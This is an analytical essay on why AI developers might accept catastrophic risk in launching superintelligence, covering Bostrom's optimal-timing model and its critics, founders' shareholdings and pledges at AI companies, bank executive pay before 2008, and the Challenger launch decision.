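The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At a moderate rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years of life today, while an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk then falls from 97% to about 44%.

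Bostrom also considers that life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, and that each additional year might be worth less than the one before. The table gives his best waiting times when the initial risk is 50%. The last two columns assume a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good as the present one.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Life twice as good, extra years worth less |
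|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The assumptions about value hardly matter when safety research progresses quickly, but when it progresses slowly they can change the answer from launching today to never launching. Impatience favours delay when people stand to gain only extra centuries in the distant future, but speed when they expect a much better life to begin on the day of the launch.

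Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He allows for this reluctance with a standard formula from economics, using a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of estimates in health economics. The correction is mild, since someone with that curvature and 40 years left would still accept a coin toss between immediate death and about 102 more years. Anyone who would refuse that bet should want to wait longer than the last column indicates.

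In 2024, the economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who uses AI to speed up economic growth and accepts a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as the AI runs. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly people lose interest in additional consumption, and the planner can tolerate much more total risk if AI also reduces mortality. In earlier work with Robert Hall, Jones had argued that as societies grow richer, more consumption adds little to people's welfare while more years of life remain valuable. On this account, a rich society has little reason to risk extinction for more growth but may have a strong reason to risk it for longer lives. The same may be true of rich developers, who will still grow old even though they have little left to buy.

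### The timing and the dangers of a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to advance rapidly once AGI is built, because researchers can then examine the real system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Until then, they must study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. He expects progress to slow after the initial burst as researchers solve the easier problems.

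If Bostrom is right, a developer should save most of the delay for after it reaches AGI. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to get there quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases, it is even worth speeding up development to begin the productive pause sooner.

The plan depends heavily on developers' willingness to stop once they have AGI. Bostrom says that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision, and in his model they always do. Someone who has hurried towards AGI for years because he wants to live longer may find it hard to wait once he has it, particularly if he has become older or sicker.

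Progress in ordinary medicine could make everyone more willing to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a breakthrough, achieved without superintelligence, that will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. People might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the danger would be very small, because most of them would still expect to be alive. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would be lower than it is over ten years today. On this reasoning, research on ageing would also make AI safer, because developers who feared death would have less to gain from rushing.

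A flawed pause in AI development might not be worthwhile, even if a perfect one would be. Governments might impose it too early, so that people think it pointless and refuse another when it matters. Work might move to secret military projects or to less careful countries. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary ban might become permanent, perhaps because each new group of decision-makers is young and healthy enough to prefer further delay.

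Bostrom finds a pause less troubling if a leading developer uses its own head start to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. However, he notes that the leading companies are at most a few months apart, so the pause would be short. He lists far more ways for a pause to go wrong than benefits it might bring, and he does not estimate how likely any of them is. The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it cannot show that pauses usually do more harm than good.

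### Objections to the calculation

Many critics have attacked the 97% figure. Bostrom has replied that it would be highly misleading to say his simple model shows such a risk to be acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and it leaves out much that matters. The paper says that the analysis does not on its own imply support for any particular policy, but the abstract does not include this warning. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

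Bostrom says in a footnote to the paper that one could replace the probability of extinction with the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. In the simple model, killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life would then be exactly as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. One critic thought that almost everyone would find the first bargain horrible, and that the second is worse because it would probably leave no future generations. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were the same. A purely selfish developer would be equally willing to accept either bargain, as long as he had the same 3% chance of surviving.

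Häggström argued in an earlier paper that nobody should risk everyone's life without consent, and the lack of consent is again one of his main complaints in *Full speed ahead!* He says that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent" and finds the omission elitist. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

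When another critic complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision. Someone else can still work out the risks and benefits for him, which is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a heart patient chooses only for himself, while the developers of superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, themselves included, and they may want to take the risk more than others do.

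Bostrom also considers only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, and leaves the interests of later generations for future work. Even slight concern for those generations changes the answer considerably. In his basic model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of about 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future people, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

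Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. Suppose the people of 1500 had believed that a ritual had a 5% chance of giving them all 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. By Bostrom's simple rule, they would have gained by trying it, but if it had failed, nobody alive today would have been born.

Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting perspective correct, but thinks it may form part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also argues that governments act more as though they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still think human extinction terrible. The critic seems to be right, and the point weakens the calculation more than it weakens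 Bostrom's reply, since the example above needed only a small sacrifice.

Children who are already alive count in the calculation, and Bostrom considers whether love for them would slow people down. An old man might prefer a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, while a young woman might prefer an earlier one because her parents are ill. Bostrom thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out. That may be true across a whole population, but it need not be true among a handful of executives. A developer with small children and no living parents would have reason to wait, and Altman's colleagues presumably hoped fatherhood would influence him in a similar way.

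Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want the gamble that the calculation supports. He suggests asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 would be worth a chance of living to 1,000. He expects most people to respond with disbelief at the question rather than accept even a 1% risk. This is a guess, but a plausible one. A supporter of the calculation might say that people don't understand what they really want, but Häggström objects to imposing a 95% risk of death on them for that reason.

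Bostrom rejects the view that seventy years or so is enough and that further years add little. He says that old age looks unattractive because people associate it with pain, illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might cure. He cites research on hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly valued their remaining time, which also makes it harder to assume that the old have little to lose. If they wouldn't give up two months for better health, they may not want to risk all their remaining years for a cure.

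A launch could also leave everyone alive without curing ageing, or the cure might reach only a few people. Suppose there is just a 1% chance that a launch we survive will give us 1,400 years of life, and that otherwise we live the usual 40. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 25%. It remains high because 1% of 1,400 years is 14 years. Bostrom's example of a 20-year gain covers some of this doubt, but he assumes that the average person shares in the benefits. A developer who expects to be among the first treated has a higher break-even risk than someone who expects to be among the last.

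The worst outcome in the paper's model is a quick death, but a badly designed AI might instead help a few powerful people dominate everyone else for a very long time. Anyone who thinks that worse than death should accept less risk than the rule allows. However, Bostrom notes that a hostile superintelligence might not kill everybody, which would make launching less dangerous than it is in the model.

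### Whether fear of ageing moves actual developers

Bostrom's calculations describe what would be in people's interests if his assumptions were right, but they are not evidence of what anyone wants. He acknowledges that people may misunderstand their interests or hide their preferences, and that some may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence.

Some of what AI developers say and do fits the idea that they hope to live longer. They often promise cures for disease, and a few prominent people in the field have invested in longevity research. Elon Musk has said that he would at least like to be alive to see what happens. This evidence is weak. A company that promises cures may be trying to please investors or the public. Curiosity about the future differs from hoping that AI will prevent one's own death, although both favour an early launch. Investments in longevity research are especially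 hard to interpret, because they suggest that a person wants to live longer, but if the research succeeds, he will have less reason to gamble on AI.

A developer may also want cures for other people's sake. Someone who lost a parent to a disease that doctors learned to treat a few years later might feel strongly that delay kills, even if he did not fear death himself. His motive would be personal but would not depend on his own survival, so he might hurry just as much at thirty as at seventy.

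Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to press ahead. Amodei seems a natural audience for it, since he has written of AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. But when Häggström guesses at Amodei's motives, he names glory and ambition, which he thinks matter more to Amodei than money, and does not mention a longer life. Häggström is hardly a neutral judge, and he offers no direct evidence. He finds the case for haste abhorrent, although he was 58 when he wrote this and the calculation gave him more reason to hurry than most AI researchers have.

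Few people sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that doctors will someday revive them, and this is some evidence against the motive. Cryonics offers at least a slim chance of a much longer life without endangering anyone else. People desperate to escape death might be expected to try it, yet Bostrom himself says that hardly anyone does, though he thinks existing methods have a decent chance of preserving the brain well enough. He blames social obstacles, such as waking up cut off from one's former life. Those obstacles may be real, but they also suggest that most people do not want extra centuries of life regardless of what they would have to give up.

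A more direct test would ask developers of different ages and states of health how much risk they would accept, first for a system that could cure ageing and then for one that could make them just as rich but not extend their lives. If the older and sicker developers accepted more risk only when they might be cured, fear of ageing would be a good explanation. Simply comparing old and young developers would be less useful, because they also differ in wealth, seniority and beliefs about how dangerous AI is, and any of these could make one group more willing to gamble.

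## Money and fame weighed against a loss shared with others

A developer who expects no extra years of life from a technology may still expect it to make her rich. Whether the money is worth the danger depends on how much she would pay to avoid a small chance of dying. Economists have estimated this for ordinary people from choices such as taking a dangerous job for slightly higher wages or paying extra for a safer car. Their estimate, called the value of a statistical life, is the money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

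Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death among them on average. The US Department of Transportation uses this $14.2 million figure in analyses with a base year of 2025, for instance to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

### Why the figure holds only for small risks

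A driver who would pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death would not agree to die tomorrow for $14.2 million, because she could never spend it. She also could not pay $14.2 million to escape certain death unless she was already rich.

Let *u*(*w*) be how good her life is when she has wealth *w*, and count death as zero, which ignores anything she leaves to her heirs. If she can gain *G* by accepting a probability *p* of dying, she should accept when

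(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* + *G*) > *u*(*w*).

Her break-even risk is therefore 1 − *u*(*w*)/*u*(*w* + *G*). This has the same form as Bostrom's rule, except that the gain is a richer life instead of a longer one. If she already has a fortune and a second one would improve her life by only 1%, her break-even risk is about 1%.

For very small risks, the same comparison gives a value of a statistical life of *u*(*w*)/*u*′(*w*), where *u*′(*w*) is the benefit of one more dollar. A richer person has a better life to lose and gets less out of an extra dollar, so the value rises with wealth. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) put the value at $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts its figure for growth in real incomes as well as for prices.

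Wealth should make developers more careful with their own lives. Suppose a founder with $20 billion would give up 1% of it, or $200 million, to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. He would then be valuing his life at $200 billion, about 14,000 times the official value of a life. A bonus that might tempt a researcher with student debt would hardly interest him.

### One death among eight billion

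Suppose a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. For a developer who values her life at the official figure of $14.2 million, avoiding the danger to herself is worth $14.20. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, as in Häggström's calculation, so the expected loss at the same value per life is about $114 billion. Spending $20 of her own money to remove the danger would be against her self-interest, although the benefit to everyone would be more than five billion times the cost.

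The founder with $20 billion would pay up to $200,000 for the same precaution, still less than one five-hundred-thousandth of the total loss. He would also refuse a delay that cost him 1% of his fortune, even if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 2,000 and so saved four million people on average.

The $114 billion figure is rough. It applies an American value of life to the whole world, though people in poorer countries would pay less because they have less. Scaled up to certain extinction, it comes to roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year, which nobody could pay. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. None of this affects the developer's own share of the deaths, which is one in eight billion.

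### Bank executives before the 2008 crisis

Companies often pay executives in shares so that they will lose money when the owners do. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) found no evidence that the banks whose chief executives had the strongest stakes did best in the financial crisis of 2008. Those banks should have done best if such stakes make executives careful.

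Fahlenbrach and Stulz's 2011 paper found some evidence of the opposite. Banks whose chief executives' interests were better aligned with those of shareholders had worse share returns and a worse return on equity (profit relative to the owners' capital). The paper also found that banks did no worse than others if they paid their chief executives more in options, the form of pay that critics blamed most. Options are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Banks that paid a larger fraction in cash bonuses did no worse either.

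The chief executives did not reduce their shareholdings before or during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they had hedged them with investments that would pay off if the shares fell, so they lost enormous sums. They would presumably have sold if they had known their banks were about to collapse. Most of them therefore seem not to have seen the danger, and a bigger stake would not have made them fear it.

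*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examined executive pay at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. The top five executives at each bank had cashed out large amounts of performance-based pay between 2000 and 2008. Most news reports had assumed that the collapse also wiped out the executives' wealth, but the researchers called this story incorrect in *Paid to Fail* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010). In a newspaper article about the study, they wrote that the executives were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by, their leadership".

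These findings are consistent with each other. Suppose an executive collects $300 million from bonuses and share sales over eight years, then loses $200 million on his remaining shares when the bank fails. He still has the $300 million he collected earlier.

The researchers disagree about what to conclude, and *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* presents both views. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that "Bank CEO incentives cannot be blamed for the credit crisis", while Bebchuk and colleagues thought people should take seriously the possibility that pay had influenced risk-taking.

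Neither study can settle this. A comparison of many banks can show whether those whose executives had larger stakes did better, but boards do not hand out stakes at random, and bold executives may both hold more shares and take more risks. If nearly all the chief executives had a lot to lose, comparing them also reveals little about how they would have behaved with nothing to lose. A study of two failed banks can show that their executives made money overall, but not that their pay caused the failures, because executives at banks that survived may have cashed out just as much.

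Aligning executives with shareholders may not make a bank safe, because shareholders can profit from a gamble that loses money overall. Suppose a bank owns $100 million in assets and owes $95 million, so its shares are worth $5 million. It can take a gamble that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $20 million, an average loss of $5 million. If the gamble succeeds, the shares are worth $15 million. If it fails, they are worth nothing, and the lenders lose the other $15 million. With the gamble, the shares are worth $7.5 million on average, up from $5 million. A chief executive who cares only about shareholders should therefore take it, unless the law makes owners pay more than they invested. This may be why banks with better-aligned executives did worse, although Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results do not prove it.

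An AI company can cause losses for people who never lent it money. At the official US value of $14.2 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would cost $14.2 trillion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its shareholders could have lost at most the value of their shares, about a tenth of the cost of such an accident.

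### What the heads of AI companies own

Anthropic's seven founders each held roughly 240 million shares before the public offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each sold 3,378,378 shares, about 1.4% of their stake, for about $280 million at the offer price of $83. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, the third day of trading. At that price, each founder's remaining shares were worth about $21 billion.

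Bad news is very expensive for founders with stakes that large. On the second day of trading, the share price fell from $97.17 to $88.91. Each founder lost nearly $2 billion on paper, about seven times what each had received from selling shares.

OpenAI, still a private company, was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Its two top executives have very different stakes. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts the stake of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Sam Altman owns no shares in OpenAI and reportedly earns a salary of around $76,000. Most of his wealth comes from investments in other companies, including Reddit, Stripe and the fusion company Helion. Some of these could benefit from an AI boom, so he may still have a financial interest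 in one.

The table shows what an executive stands to gain or lose financially in each position.

| Position | The company prospers | The company collapses but people survive | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsold shares | The shares rise in value | The shares become worthless | The shares are useless |
| Cashed-out shares | No further gain | The cash is safe | The cash is useless |
| No shares | No direct gain | No direct loss | No direct loss |

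Human extinction would kill all three executives, so selling their shares would not protect them from the worst disaster. Shares matter more for smaller disasters, in which the company could fail and its executives could survive, and for the temptation to launch early.

### How a small sale can make a founder bolder

A founder who sells half his shares halves the money he can gain or lose from a risky launch. If he cared only about his average wealth, the sale would therefore not change which gambles he took with the company. But most people fear poverty more than they want a second fortune, and a small sale can remove much of that fear.

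Suppose a founder values each doubling of his wealth equally, a common assumption in economics. He has $20 billion in company shares and $1 million elsewhere. A risky launch will either double the company's value or destroy it. Success would double his wealth once, but failure would undo about 14 doublings, because $20 billion is roughly $1 million doubled 14 times. He breaks even when the chance of failure is about 6.5%.

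If he first sells $280 million of his shares, he loses only about six doublings in a failure and still gains almost a full one in a success. His break-even chance of failure rises to about 14%, so selling 1.4% of his shares more than doubles the risk he is willing to take with the company.

This calculation probably overstates the effect of Anthropic's share sale, since its founders may already have had plenty of other money. But it does show why the percentage of shares an executive still holds is a poor guide to how cautious he will be. The money he has safely put away may matter more, as Bebchuk and colleagues' work on the two banks also suggests.

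Anthropic's founders cannot sell most of their remaining shares yet. Canelakes reports that their restrictions last up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, with some shares eligible for release after about 180 days. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A founder who has to wait a year wants the share price to be high when the year ends. That gives the founder a reason to avoid a scandal but also to launch something impressive, and it does little to discourage harm that will appear only after the shares are sold.

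The founders could also sell shares without giving up control. Together they hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, however many ordinary shares they own, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. In principle, they could keep deciding how much risk the company takes after most of their own money was safe.

### Financial pressure without shares

An executive with no shares in his company has no direct financial reason to rush, but he also has one less reason for caution, because he loses nothing directly if the company's value collapses. Altman still seems unlikely to act as if money did not matter, because OpenAI needs so much of it. Mint reported that the company had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought in its latest round.

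Anthropic has similar pressures. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Whoever runs such a company, whether or not they own any of it, has to find customers or investors to pay these bills, and a long delay would make that harder.

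Even when a company waits, it is hard to separate these pressures from concern about safety. OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. But Brockman described the first half of the year as "pretty rough", and private investors had been less eager than the company hoped. Safety concerns and these financial difficulties may both explain the decision.

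The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would put safety or their mission ahead of money. Altman told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He added that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). More cash does make it easier to survive a delay. But neither man gave up anything by making these statements, and public shareholders will complain every time a company slows down.

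### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the last private share price in October. At the public offer price a month later, it was worth about $112 billion. According to Canelakes, the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

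If the founders all keep their promise, each will be left with about $4 billion at the offer price and will personally gain only a fifth as much from any rise in the shares. This considerably weakens the reason to hurry for a founder who wants the money for himself.

It may do much less for someone who cares about the charities. If a delay knocked 10% off the share price, each founder would have about $1.6 billion less to give. A founder who believed that a good charity could save a life for $5,000 would count this as 320,000 lives not saved. He might then feel obliged to launch, and feel better about it than a greedy founder would. Generosity is a safeguard only if he also counts the people the launch might kill. With eight billion people alive, an increase of 0.004 percentage points in the chance of extinction would mean 320,000 more expected deaths, enough to cancel out the lives saved.

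The value of much of Anthropic's other giving also depends on its share price. The company put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises by 50% over a set baseline. About half of its employees have joined a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, giving three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion. These programmes may do a great deal of good, but they also give staff who don't care about getting rich a reason to want a high share price.

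Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This removes their private gain more firmly than a pledge they could take back, although the nonprofit still has more to spend if the company does well.

### Fame, curiosity and control

Altman has been chief executive for seven years without owning shares, so something other than a direct stake must keep him there. He now calls his decision not to take shares a mistake. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports him saying that the decision confused many people because it departs from the usual reasons for founding a company. He told Vanity Fair it was a "big trust-destroying thing". People may find a founder who wants money easier to understand than one whose reward they cannot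 identify.

Fame is an obvious possible motive, and Häggström suspects it in Amodei. Altman told the podcaster Raj Shamani, in the interview that Infobae reported, that nobody could build superintelligence without having a crazy life, and that he saw this as a drawback. People seldom admit to wanting fame, so his answer is weak evidence that he doesn't want it. Amodei has said that his father died of a disease that later became curable, so he may also want faster medical research for other people's sake.

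Fame and curiosity also affect caution differently. A scientist who wants to know whether a machine will work gets her answer as soon as she switches it on. No later disaster can take that away, so curiosity gives her little reason to prevent one. A disaster can destroy her reputation, but this gives her a reason for caution only if she expects people to trace the harm to her while she still cares. Thomas Midgley received some of chemistry's highest honours for his work, and his reputation collapsed only decades after his death, when the damage from leaded petrol and the refrigerants he developed had become clear.

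Altman suggested another motive when Shamani asked why so many people who had helped start the AI boom, including Amodei, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, had ended up in rival companies. Altman replied, without naming anyone, that many people come to trust only themselves to build the technology because so much is at stake. He competes with most of the people Shamani named, so he is not a neutral witness, and the description may fit him as well. People who think this way may find a technology harder to leave alone the more dangerous they believe it is, because the danger makes it more important who is in charge.

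## Jobs and promotion

Most people who build a dangerous technology will never own much of it or become famous for it, but they can lose a job, a promotion or their boss's good opinion. These stakes often favour going ahead. When a manager delays a launch, her superiors soon know that it was her decision. If she goes ahead, a disaster is unlikely, may come years later, and would leave many people to share the blame.

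Suppose a manager has doubts about a machine she is supposed to launch tomorrow. If she delays, she will certainly lose a $20,000 bonus. If she launches, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that kills seven people, and after a disaster there is a 50% chance that her company will dismiss her, so her chance of losing her job is 1%. If dismissal would cost her $1 million in future earnings, launching costs her $10,000 on average, half as much as delaying. If she thinks only about her career, she launches. At the official US value of $14.2 million per life, the expected loss to the seven people is about $2 million, a hundred times her bonus.

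Harsher punishment for disasters would not help much. Even if the company were certain to dismiss her after a disaster, her expected loss would be $20,000, which only equals the bonus, and no one could punish her further once she had lost her career. It would be easier to reduce what a delay costs her. If postponing the launch cost her $5,000, she would wait.

She also gets no credit for a correct decision to delay, because nobody learns whether the machine would have failed. A rival who launches ten times, at a 2% risk each time, has about an 82% chance of never causing a disaster, and he will probably look like the better judge. A company that promotes people on their results may therefore fill its senior posts with people who took risks and were lucky.

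In some jobs, career stakes favour caution instead, because they favour whichever mistake is harder to trace to the person who made it. A drug regulator who approves a harmful medicine can expect newspapers to name her, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that she could have saved them. Doctors who are cautious with patients for fear of legal consequences are in a similar position.

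### The decision to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Morton Thiokol had built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

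On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they were worried about the freezing night ahead. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, gas had leaked past the first of the two seals in a joint and blackened the grease behind it. The engineers expected Challenger's O-rings to be about 29°F (−2°C).

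George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He said the rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs. Boisjoly writes in *Telecon Meeting* that the senior executive present, Jerry Mason, then asked the other managers in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that nobody answered. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives voted without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended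 the launch.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". A manager who annoys his company's major customer has reason to worry about his own future, but none of the testimony in the commission's chapter on the decision mentions anyone's promotion or pay. Boisjoly felt the managers were under great pressure, but said he could not speak for them. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking. The commission also blamed the "unrelenting pressure" of an accelerating flight schedule (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1986), which affected whole organizations.

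One man's concern for his own reputation did favour delay. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told NASA's managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told them to fly the rocket outside its tested limits. He had pictured himself answering for a disaster, which made the distant penalty as vivid as the immediate one. According to the commission, the managers told him that it was not his concern.

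Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rocket was ready to fly, but that evening "the roles kind of switched" and his team tried to prove that it would fail. They could not prove this, and when NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he lacked the data to do it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that a proof that all the joints would fail would have been wrong anyway, because five of them held. Engineers who must prove that a disaster will happen can almost never stop one that is only possible, even if their managers would not punish them for trying.

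The people who understood the danger, the people who made the final decision and the people at risk were three separate groups. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the NASA officials who ran the shuttle programme, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Another commission member, General Donald Kutyna, compared the case to a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, and said that after such an argument, "I think I would tell the pilot".

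### Calculation or mistake

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the disaster because she thought it was a typical case of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, explains that such managers weigh costs and benefits, and that self-interest, economics or politics leads them to do wrong or cause harm intentionally. The manager with the $20,000 bonus fits this description well.

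When Vaughan read the documents behind the report in the National Archives, she decided that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used and therefore how they made decisions. In an account of her research, she writes that the accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct". She uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people gradually accept a departure from what they once thought safe because nothing has yet gone wrong. Mulloy, for instance, had waived a launch restriction imposed because of the O-rings for six flights in a row. A calculating manager might do this to keep to the schedule, but an honest one might also do it after seeing the shuttle return safely each time and concluding that the damage to the O-rings was tolerable.

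Some of the testimony supports her. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the engineering facts. Mulloy told the commission after the disaster that he still thought the issue had been one for his level to settle, which he would be unlikely to say if he were hiding a guilty calculation. NASA's managers also had a technical reason to doubt that cold caused the leaks, since gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

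The managers' reasoning was still poor. They told themselves that the second O-ring would hold if the first failed, even though NASA had classified the joint since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. They also relied on tests in which O-rings sealed at 30°F. Boisjoly objected that the tests used a solid block of metal, which could not flex as the real joint did. He blamed the reversal on "intense customer intimidation" and called the private meeting unethical.

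Careerism and honest error are harder to tell apart than this dispute suggests. In the earlier example, launching stops being in the manager's interest once the chance of disaster rises above 4%. An explosion was also about the worst thing that could happen to the careers of the people who approved the launch. Even a ruthless careerist would have launched Challenger only if he thought an explosion unlikely, and in Vaughan's account the managers mistakenly thought it was. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know what the same managers would have decided if a delay had not hurt them. Vaughan's evidence makes it unlikely that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but it does not show that they would have read the data the same way if no customer had been waiting.

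### What happened to Roger Boisjoly

Boisjoly told his story in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. His trouble began more with his testimony than with his objection to the launch. When he gave the commission a packet of his memos, the company's lawyer was upset, and the president of Thiokol's aerospace operations later scolded him for airing the company's dirty laundry. Boisjoly learned that the same man had ordered that he be kept away from NASA. Other people presented his technical work on the new joint, sometimes after changing it without telling him.

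The commission's chairman was visibly angry when Boisjoly and McDonald described their new assignments. After senators rebuked Thiokol, the company officially restored both men to their old positions, but Boisjoly considered this superficial. He wrote that some colleagues who had kept quiet received promotions, and that people who had refused to face the faults of the old joint were directing the design of the new one. At a meeting in May 1986, the chief executive made it sound as though the two men were on probation and would be forgiven if they worked hard.

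Boisjoly went on sick leave that July and did not return. From January 1987 he received disability payments of 60% of his former salary, which were to stop after two years. This account is his own, and he had come to despise his employer, but the dates and payments are easier to trust than his reading of other people's motives. The American Association for the Advancement of Science later gave him a prize for his honesty, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*, and he spent his final years lecturing on workplace ethics.

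He lost his career at Thiokol even though his warning had been right and a presidential commission had publicly agreed with him. A young engineer there would almost certainly have learned that giving such a warning could end a career. Someone whose warning turns out to be wrong, or whose managers listen so that nothing happens, can expect even less protection.

### China's death ceilings

In 2004, the Chinese government tried to make deaths hurt an official's career as much as slow economic growth did. It gave each province a yearly limit on deaths in several kinds of accident and published the counts in the *People's Daily*. Provincial officials who exceeded these "death ceilings" would find it harder to get promoted. In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), the economist Raymond Fisman gives the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300. An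 official there suffered no consequences if 1,300 people died, but probably would not get ahead if 1,301 did.

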